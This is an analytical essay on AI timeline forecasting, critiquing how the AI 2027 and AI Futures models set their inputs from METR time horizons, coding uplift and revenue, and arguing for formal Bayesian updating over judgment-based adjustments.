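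titotal also complained that the simulation treated the starting horizon and the 10% shrinkage as exactly known. Lifland added uncertainty about the shrinkage in an update dated May 2025. He thought uncertainty about the starting horizon would make little difference.

### A fitted curve that the simulation did not use

Lifland preferred a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering tasks. That is roughly the score the best human could reach with eight hours per task. The method then adds the estimated time AI needs to move from those tidy tasks to real work at an AI company.

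The modelers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the best RE-Bench scores so far. They could not tell from the scores where the curve would level off, so they assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. The fitted curve reached a score of 1.5 in 2026. titotal then read the code and found no function that used the RE-Bench data. Instead, the simulation drew the date from ranges that each forecaster had set by judgment: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

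When titotal also estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that AI had nearly reached its maximum score already. Lifland rejected that result because reference solutions score 1.0 and the fitted ceiling was only about half that. He was right, but the knowledge that higher scores are possible belongs in a prior, which a Bayesian fit would have combined with the data. Lifland and Jurkovic instead fitted a curve, looked at it and wrote down different dates. Their write-up listed those dates, but Lifland agreed that it should have explained the adjustment more clearly. He also conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point and was partly a result of time pressure.

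The remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases, working without automatic feedback and getting cheaper, had even less data behind them. All the forecasters had seen the same benchmark results, but their estimates differed. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps beyond time horizon add up to about 25 months, and Jurkovic's to about 17. Estimates from forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who contributed to the same write-up, add up to about 62. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch reported an overall median of 2033 for his team, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

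### Six stories, one set of points

To show how little the data settled, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data points. In the first, each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and the horizon became infinite by 2030. In the second, growth sped up more gently, so the horizon was only a few months by 2030 and never became infinite. Each curve had three adjustable parameters, and they fitted the data about equally well.

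Fitting the curve with shrinking doubling times gave a first doubling of 4.6 months, with each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen 4.5 months and 10%, so fitting that curve would hardly have changed their inputs. The disagreement was over which curve to use and how much speed-up to add to it.

titotal then drew six futures, each with a plausible excuse for the points it missed, and endorsed none of them.

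| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings shrink by 20% each | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's shrinking doublings, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024 and 2025 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
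| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and agreed that one can draw many lines through the data. But the table doesn't show that fitting is useless, since a modeler could give each story a prior weight and update the weights with new measurements. In 2025, people updated more informally. When GPT-5 came out in August, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that its horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, and a commenter called this strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year.

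The commenter was looking at a graph that the AI 2027 team had circulated but that the model had not produced. Lifland later apologised for the graph, which also contained a coding error. Without AI speeding up research, the model's own formulas give a time horizon of about 35 minutes for August 2025, whether or not each doubling takes less time than the last. GPT-5's result could therefore count slightly against a doubling time of 4.5 months, but it provided almost no evidence about the shape of the curve. Writing down a likelihood would have made this obvious.

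### The modelers' defence

titotal argued that a model needs strong conceptual reasons or validation against data before people base life decisions on it, and that extra parameters make a poorly tested model worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that they would have liked more validation, but that it was not feasible for every part of a model that included all the important factors. If they left those factors out, they would only have to adjust for them by intuition afterwards, where readers could not see it.

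They also defended adjusting estimates by judgment when a forecaster has reason to think a trend will mislead. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". They still thought a flawed model was better than none. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, and refusing to give a number usually means assuming it is far away.

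The modelers have the better argument on whether to publish, because readers can find the errors in a published model, as titotal did, but not in someone's intuition. Their point about feasibility applies to fewer of the inputs than it seems to. Nobody could have validated the required horizon or the effect of superhuman coders on research in 2025, but the doubling time, its shrinkage and the present speed-up all had implications for the past that critics could check.

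The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections they prompted, along with a few smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Nine of the 27 months came from fixing the coding error, and most of the rest came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Almost none of the shift came from new measurements, so the modelers would have missed most of it even with a perfect fit of the doubling time, unless they had also compared the whole simulation with the past.

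### Did the trend break?

Since then the measured doubling time has fallen further. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks to its set and removed flawed ones. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the figure for the years since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months.

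| Period | Doubling time in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 | METR's original series |
| 2024 to early 2025 | 3.5, from few systems | METR's original series |
| 2024 | 6.1 | Greenblatt |
| 2025, to August | 4.4 | Greenblatt |
| 2023 onwards, original tasks | 5.4 | METR |
| 2023 onwards, revised tasks | 4.3 | METR |
| Latest figure, November 2026 | 3.6 | Kinniment and colleagues |

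The direction of the trend is clear, but its timing is uncertain. Doubling-time estimates that centre on 2024 range from 3.5 to 6.1 months, depending on which systems the analyst includes. The choice of tasks alone moved the estimate for the years since 2023 by about a fifth. Time horizons for individual systems are even noisier. METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for recent systems. Errors in the human task times seem to matter less for the trend, since ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for them changes doubling times by less than 10%.

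By November 2026 the best public systems had horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have given only about 7 hours by then. Doubling every 4.5 months would have given 22 hours, and a first doubling of 4.5 months, with each later one 10% shorter than the last, would have given 48. The newer figure comes from a new set of harder tasks, so the comparison is rough. It still counts heavily against the seven-month trend, but doesn't yet show which of the other two fits better.

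One reading is that reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts tasks and learns from which attempts succeed, temporarily sped up the growth of time horizons. Companies greatly expanded this kind of training starting in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It projected that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

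Another reading is that the curve is steepening because AI now helps to build AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was contributing to the research.

Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure from November. So the slowdown that the step reading predicts had not happened by then, but growth had not clearly sped up either. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, starting from 4.5 months in March 2025, the doubling time would have been about 2.7 months when horizons reached 27 hours. But a measured doubling time is an average over a period, so it lags when growth is speeding up. I expect another year of data to separate the two readings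 much better than the past two years have.

Part of the apparent break may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best horizons at 50% success crossed this easy stretch between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so steady progress would have looked like a speed-up. The easy stretch can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly past 30 minutes, where each doubling is harder.

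### Fitting a trend that can break

A break is a good reason not to fit one straight line to the whole record. It is a much weaker reason not to fit at all, because a model can include the break. The simplest version has one doubling time, T₁, before an unknown date τ and another, T₂, after it:

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/T₁, for t up to τ

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + τ/T₁ + (t − τ)/T₂, for t after τ

The data then update τ, T₁ and T₂ together. Old points have little influence on T₂, as someone worried about breaks should want, but they still help to show how far single systems scatter around the trend and give some idea of how often breaks happen. If one break in about seven years is typical, the chance of another within two years is 1 − e^(−2/7), or about 25%. One break is very thin evidence for a rate, so the forecast would depend heavily on the prior for that rate and should be wide.

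Blending the old and new trends by judgment can leave a forecast too close to the old one. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Doubling every four months would also have given about 40 hours, so her median was much closer to the long-run trend than to the faster one.

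Less than two months later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative. Because the interval was so wide, a formal update on this one result would have been smaller than hers, but it would still have moved probability towards the faster trend.

Lifland and Jurkovic faced the same choice in April 2025. Their doubling time of 4.5 months lies between the long-run figure of 7 and the recent figure of 3.5. Jurkovic's ten doublings would take 45 months at their rate, 70 at the long-run rate and 35 at the recent one. If the break was real, the future probably resembled one of the two trends more than their average, and a model with a break would have given two clusters of dates. To their credit, their range of 2.5 to 9 months covered both trends, but they put the most weight on values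 in between.

Finding a break also requires a fitted trend to compare new data with, as Roodman had for the world economy. The growth since 2024 looked unusual because it differed from METR's long-run fit.

No model of breaks would have settled how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend would still reach the horizons that Lifland and Jurkovic chose almost two years apart, and nothing in METR's series would narrow that gap.

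## December 2025 to August 2026: parameters tied to measurements

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 timelines model with one that forecasts both timelines and takeoff. The new model still used METR's time horizons to date the automation of coding, so the forecasters had to guess how long a time horizon an AI would need to automate coding. In August 2026 they added two other measurements that could also be used to date it. Each revision tied the inputs more closely to current data, but none produced a posterior. The forecasters looked at the data, chose new inputs and ran the simulations forward again.

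### From coding to self-improvement

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) outlines three stages of AI progress. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AIs. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

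The same equations apply throughout. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. Automation gives the company more coding labour, with strongly diminishing returns: by default, a hundred times as many coders working in parallel are worth only about ten times the speed. Coding labour and computation together determine how many experiments the company gets through, X. If T is research taste and S is software efficiency, then

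g(S) = T × X × S^(−β)

where β measures how much harder research gets as software improves.

How fast takeoff runs depends largely on whether taste can improve quickly enough to outweigh β. Suppose that AI does all the research with fixed computation and no further gains in coding, and that each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste. T then grows in proportion to S^m, so g(S) is proportional to S^(m − β), and progress speeds up if m is larger than β. The length of each doubling of research speed, relative to the one before, is

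b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Eli Lifland chose median values of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, which give a b of 1.2, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. The takeoff model published with AI 2027 had used a b of about 0.7. Most of the difference comes from m, which the modelers now estimated from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on various other measures. Before allowing for growth in computation, this one plug-in estimate changed the typical result from doublings that get shorter to doublings that get longer. The range around the estimate is wide, and doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

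### Turning a time horizon into a threshold

Cotra had used biology to estimate the effective compute needed for transformative AI. The AI Futures Project thought that benchmark trends were better evidence by 2025, so it used METR's time horizon series to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. Matching the model's effective compute at each date with METR's time horizon for that date gives a trend of horizon against effective compute. The modelers extend this trend until it reaches the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs, and take the effective compute at that point as the threshold. They then set the coding automation curve to reach 100% at that threshold and to match their estimate of how much AI helps programmers today.

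A simplified calculation shows how much of the threshold comes from data. If the horizon is now half an hour and doubles every 5.5 months, while effective compute grows at Epoch AI's estimate of 10.7-fold a year, each doubling takes about 0.47 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Daniel Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years, which is 13.6 doublings and 6.4 orders of magnitude away. Lifland's median was 125 years, which is 18.9 doublings and 8.9 orders of magnitude away. METR's data determine how much effective compute each doubling takes, but the gap of 2.5 orders of magnitude between the two forecasters comes entirely from judgment.

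For the inputs that matter most, the division between data and guesses is roughly this:

| Input | Estimate in December 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of horizons now | 5.5 months | METR's data, weighed by judgment |
| How much easier each doubling gets | Somewhat easier | Theoretical argument and judgment |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | 3 years (Kokotajlo), 125 years (Lifland) | Judgment |
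| Coding uplift now | As if the company had 1.8 times as many programmers | Judgment, informed by surveys and trials |
| Speed of research with unlimited coding labour | 2 to 201 times today's | Judgment about a case nobody has seen |
| How fast research taste improves | 0.248 doublings per doubling of effective compute | History of other AI abilities |

### What the guesses decide

With his other settings fixed, Kokotajlo got an Automated Coder in 2029 if each doubling of the horizon was easier than the last, and in 2034 if all doublings were equally hard. Using a doubling time of four months, close to the pace since 2024, moved the 2034 date up to 2030. Thomas Kwa of METR found a larger effect with other settings. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), varying only the parameter for the shape of the curve, one of 33 in the model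 Kokotajlo used, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Kokotajlo doubted that he should have left the other settings unchanged. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which equal doublings never reach. Someone who insists on equal doublings must therefore mean something else by a horizon, and would probably also choose a different requirement for the Automated Coder. If so, changing only the shape exaggerates its effect. A prior that linked the shape to the requirement would avoid this.

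One reader questioned whether the shape should affect the date at all. The arguments for easier doublings are mostly about how horizons relate to ability, and are not reasons to expect ability itself to grow faster. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace programmers. That is reasonable if the required horizon is known, but that horizon was among the model's least certain inputs.

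Changes to the model's structure moved the forecast more than new evidence did. The AI Futures Project ran both models with Lifland's median inputs and compared their dates for a superhuman coder, the milestone of the AI 2027 forecast. When both assumed easier doublings, the date moved from January 2027 in the earlier model to December 2031 in the later one.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
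| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computation and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computation as well as labour | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than the old model's median inputs implied. The two-year item came from correcting how the model handled diminishing returns and from a less generous way of filling in the years between now and full automation. Kokotajlo likewise thought that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the parameter values, and he expected little such evidence in the following year.

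### A smaller model with the same difficulty

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons and research taste. It predicts the share of AI research that AI can do, and its median date for more than 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa drew each basic assumption independently from a triangular distribution, based on "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around", so this model also uses forward Monte Carlo.

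He wanted to test the model on the years before 2026 but thought this was probably not feasible, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. This is a better reason than most for not testing a model, because if its main effect has only just begun, older data provide little evidence of the effect's size.

Yet Kwa also sketched how the short record could rule out some dates. In his model, if AI does a share f of the work and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, the speed-up, or uplift, is 1/(1 − f). An uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 would mean that f was 37.5%. If f was at most 20% a year earlier, then ln(f/(1 − f)), which grows steadily along an S-shaped curve, would have risen by at least 0.88 in a year. At that pace, f would reach 95% about four years later. Kwa concluded that even rough guesses about uplift should count against dates as late as 2049.

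Lifland answered that there was too little evidence about present uplift, or about whether automation follows such a curve. A modeler could still include the observation and account for these doubts with a wide likelihood, which would shift the forecast only a little.

### April 2026: new data, new guesses

In April the AI Futures Project added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and switched to METR's revised set of tasks. Kokotajlo then cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They did so because the revised tasks showed a faster trend, the new systems had continued the fast pace since 2024, and they had analysed the older data points further. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder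 moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Most of Kokotajlo's shift seems to have come from the shorter doubling time, the input with the better data. If all doublings take equally long, going from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which saves about six months at four months each. Shortening a dozen remaining doublings from 5.5 months to 4 saves 18 months. If later doublings are faster, both savings shrink, especially the first, because it comes from removing the last and shortest doublings.

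The lower requirement is harder to assess because Opus 4.6 influenced both inputs. Its measured horizon supported the faster doubling time, and its usefulness supported the lower requirement. These are separate pieces of evidence only if the system was more useful than its horizon would predict. If Kokotajlo was impressed by the same long tasks that METR had measured, he counted one success twice. A joint model would predict how useful an AI with a given horizon should be, and would change the requirement only if the AI's actual usefulness differed from that prediction.

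The forecasters considered other evidence without stating how much weight they gave it. They mentioned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner than the forecasters did. If nobody at the companies expected an early date, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be some evidence for it. This is sound Bayesian reasoning, but without a likelihood ratio nobody can tell how far it should move the median.

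### August 2026: extrapolating uplift

In August Lifland and colleagues offered three ways to set the threshold: time horizon, company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. They preferred uplift because the value that corresponds to an Automated Coder is much easier to guess. Their simple version assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. If u₀ is today's uplift and D the doubling time of the excess, uplift after t months is

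u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Solving for the time at which uplift reaches the required value u* gives

t = D × log₂((u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

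| Input changed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Requirement of 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2 today | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | 44 | April 2030 |

The requirement now matters little, which is an improvement on time horizons. But the date still shifts by more than two and a half years depending on the value chosen for today's uplift, which should be the easiest input to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, employees' estimates averaged 4. Kokotajlo chose 2 after also considering a private estimate of 1.7 by Ryan Greenblatt, which covered all AI research labour.

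Some of this disagreement may arise because the surveys and trials measure different things. METR (2026) worked through a case in which researchers produce eight times as much code but no more of anything else. If they spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives an overall uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Combining the results in a likelihood would require specifying which quantity each survey or trial measured.

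Kokotajlo first estimated the doubling time from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. He lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest system, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-term trend, and then to 5 months out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgment. He accepted that employees probably exaggerate, but argued that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration is growing.

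That holds if employees overstate the excess by a constant factor. If they instead overstate the whole figure by a fifth, the true values are 1.04 and 3.33, and the excess has doubled 5.8 times rather than 3.6. Correcting for this bias lowers the estimate of today's uplift but raises the estimate of its growth rate, and the two changes partly cancel in the forecast. Both inputs depend on the same survey, so a modeler who sets them separately can miss that correcting one also changes the other.

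### Calibrating the full model

The full model's coding module has three adjustable features: today's uplift, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and the effective compute at which AI can do them all. In the versions based on time horizon or revenue, the extrapolated trend sets this compute threshold. In the uplift version, the forecasters give the present doubling time of the excess, and the model calculates the threshold consistent with it.

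This is calibration: the modelers choose the threshold that reproduces two figures about the present. It links the inputs better than re-guessing each one, because a new estimate of uplift growth now changes the threshold automatically. But the model has just enough freedom to match those two figures exactly, whatever they are, so a good match isn't evidence for the model and a poor fit can't reveal a bad survey. Fitting the model to a series of uplift measurements with error bars would make it possible to test the model and detect bad surveys. In December, Kokotajlo had wanted such a series, ideally with a good study every six months for several years, but nobody had one.

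The modelers did fit a curve to revenue. Annual revenue at the leading AI company had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which was rising by about 15 points a year, so the fit implied roughly tenfold growth a year. They expected growth to slow soon, so they overrode the fitted value with median rates of five- to sevenfold a year, a judgment call like the one made on the RE-Bench curve in the AI 2027 forecast. They then guessed what revenue an Automated Coder would bring.

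The forecasters treated evidence about research taste the same way. After seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 (in different units from m above). Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher than the estimates of Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead. A measurement that agrees with a forecaster's median gives no reason to change the median, but it should usually narrow the range around it.

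### Mixing the three methods

Each forecaster gave each method a weight, with the most on uplift, and the model combined the three distributions of dates in a weighted mixture, as Cotra had combined her anchors. A mixture suits someone who thinks one of the methods is right but doesn't know which. The weights don't change when a method predicts well or badly, so the mixture isn't a posterior given all three measurements.

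When the methods agree, mixing them also doesn't make the forecast more precise than any one of them. If each gives the same median with a standard deviation of one year, the mixture also has a standard deviation of one year. If the methods were three independent measurements of the same date, and the prior was nearly flat, multiplying their likelihoods would cut the standard deviation to 0.58 years, or about seven months.

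Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, so he made his final forecast slightly more confident. This was an informal, cautious version of multiplying the methods' likelihoods. He was right to be cautious, because the methods share the same projections of computation and staff, and the same person chose their inputs. The forecasters admitted that they might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their views. They had tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

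### Adjustments on top of the model

The forecasters treat the model's output as one consideration among several, and publish an "all-things-considered" forecast as well. In August these were their dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
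| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moves the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. This kind of adjustment has worked before. One version of the AI 2027 model put a superhuman coder in December 2028, Lifland said 2030, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. Allowing for errors in a model is sensible, because a posterior computed inside the model would leave them out. But the adjustment should shrink as the model's predictions succeed and grow as they fail, and no rule requires this.

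Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and reduced it to 60%. To carry the change through to later milestones, Halstead reweighted the simulations to match the adjusted dates. Each simulation gets a weight proportional to q(t)/p(t), where t is its arrival date, p(t) is the model's probability density for that date, and q(t) is the density the forecaster prefers.

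Reweighting uses the same arithmetic as conditioning, but the weights come from an opinion about the answer rather than the probability of an observation. They can also shift estimates that the opinion gives no reason to change. Halstead's later dates were partly due to unknown problems outside the model. Reweighting represents this by favouring simulations in which, for example, AI improves slowly, and those simulations may also have slower takeoffs. This makes doubt about the model look like evidence about its parameters.

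The reasons for informal updates are also hard to trace. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians for when AI will at least match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Lifland's median fell from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year, but he had forgotten exactly why he made either change. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 because an early version of the AI 2027 model convinced him, though he suspected it did so because recent events had already changed his intuitions.

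Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were a little over two years apart before April 2026 and still were in August, although both had seen the same data. When a reader raised the similar gap in their forecasts for expert-level AI, Lifland called it somewhat concerning. Even a shared likelihood might not have closed the gap, because their disagreement probably lies in inputs that the data barely constrain.

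### Rescaling AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contained dated predictions, which offered another way to use data. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
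| Horizon at 80% success | The April 2025 model's central path | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research | Rising through 2025 | Behind, mainly because the graders lowered their estimate for early 2025 |

The overall pace was about 65%. By July 2026 more data had raised it to about 75%, and in August the forecasters gave a range of 70% to 90%.

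Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace gives a new waiting time, and so a new date. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and had AI automating coding by about the start of 2027, about 20.5 months later. At a pace of 75%, the wait is 27 months, which gives mid-2027. At 65%, it is 31.5 months, which gives late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computation and staff to grow more slowly in future, and including that slowdown in the AI Futures Model moved the 65% date to mid-2028.

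This is a much better use of data than leaving a scenario ungraded, and it tests predictions that the forecasters wrote down in advance. But a single multiplier can't represent revenue running ahead while benchmarks fall behind. The February grades also gave figures from 58% to 84%, depending on whether the graders averaged categories or single predictions and whether they used means or medians. Dividing 20.5 months by those figures gives dates from April 2027 to March 2028. To write a likelihood, forecasters would have to specify how noisy each measure is and how closely it tracks progress towards automated coding, and those choices would set the weights.

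Rescaling also reuses evidence. The grades include time horizons, revenue and uplift, the three measurements that set the threshold in the August model. Kokotajlo nevertheless listed the rescaled scenario as another source of evidence and found its agreement with the other three methods interesting. If some data favour an early date by 3 to 1, counting them twice raises the ratio to 9 to 1. But he moved his forecast only one month earlier because of the rescaling, so any double counting had little effect.

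## November 2026: simulations filtered on a new measurement

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic, the kind of data the AI Futures Project had said it was eager to get. The forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the measurement and left the priors unchanged, rather than revising the model's inputs by hand again. This is the clearest case so far of a timeline model being conditioned on data, though it was awkward that the model had assigned the data a very low probability.

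### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

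The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. It rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

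Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate from Anthropic was about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

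Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted version.

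*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. This supports the estimate of 1.9, but the two measures are not independent because they cover the same company over much the same period.

### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

The AI Futures Model already includes growth in computation and staff. To compare it with METR's result, the forecasters needed the part of the acceleration that comes from AI. If a is the total acceleration and s is the share due to AI, a simple way to get it is

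a_AI = 1 + s × (a − 1)

With METR's 1.9 and 80%, this gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7.

Speeding up progress 1.7-fold requires far more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Cotra explains why, using the case in which AI doubles the pace of progress. Effective compute also grows through larger training runs, so doubling its growth through software alone requires software to improve more than twice as fast. If software normally contributes a share w of the growth, it has to improve 1 + 1/w times as fast, which is 3 times if w is one half and 2.5 times if w is two thirds.

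Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. For a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, Cotra gets 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast.

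Few forecasters had expected a speed-up this large. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the team's, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

The figure was also about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although the July tally by Lifland and Kokotajlo had quantitative measures moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace. The tally also covered benchmarks, revenue and company valuations, so progress can be behind on most measures and ahead on this one. A model fitted to all of them would have to account for both results.

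### The filter, step by step

1. Keep the existing model and the priors for all its inputs.
2. Draw a value for every input and run the model forward, many times over.
3. In each run, look up how much AI is speeding up progress in November 2026.
4. Discard the run if that figure does not match 1.7.
5. Read the forecast from the dates in the remaining runs.

The first two steps are ordinary forward Monte Carlo. The third and fourth supply a likelihood. If θ stands for the inputs of one run, A(θ) for its speed-up in November 2026 and ε for the tolerance, then

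P(D | θ) = 1 if |A(θ) − 1.7| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

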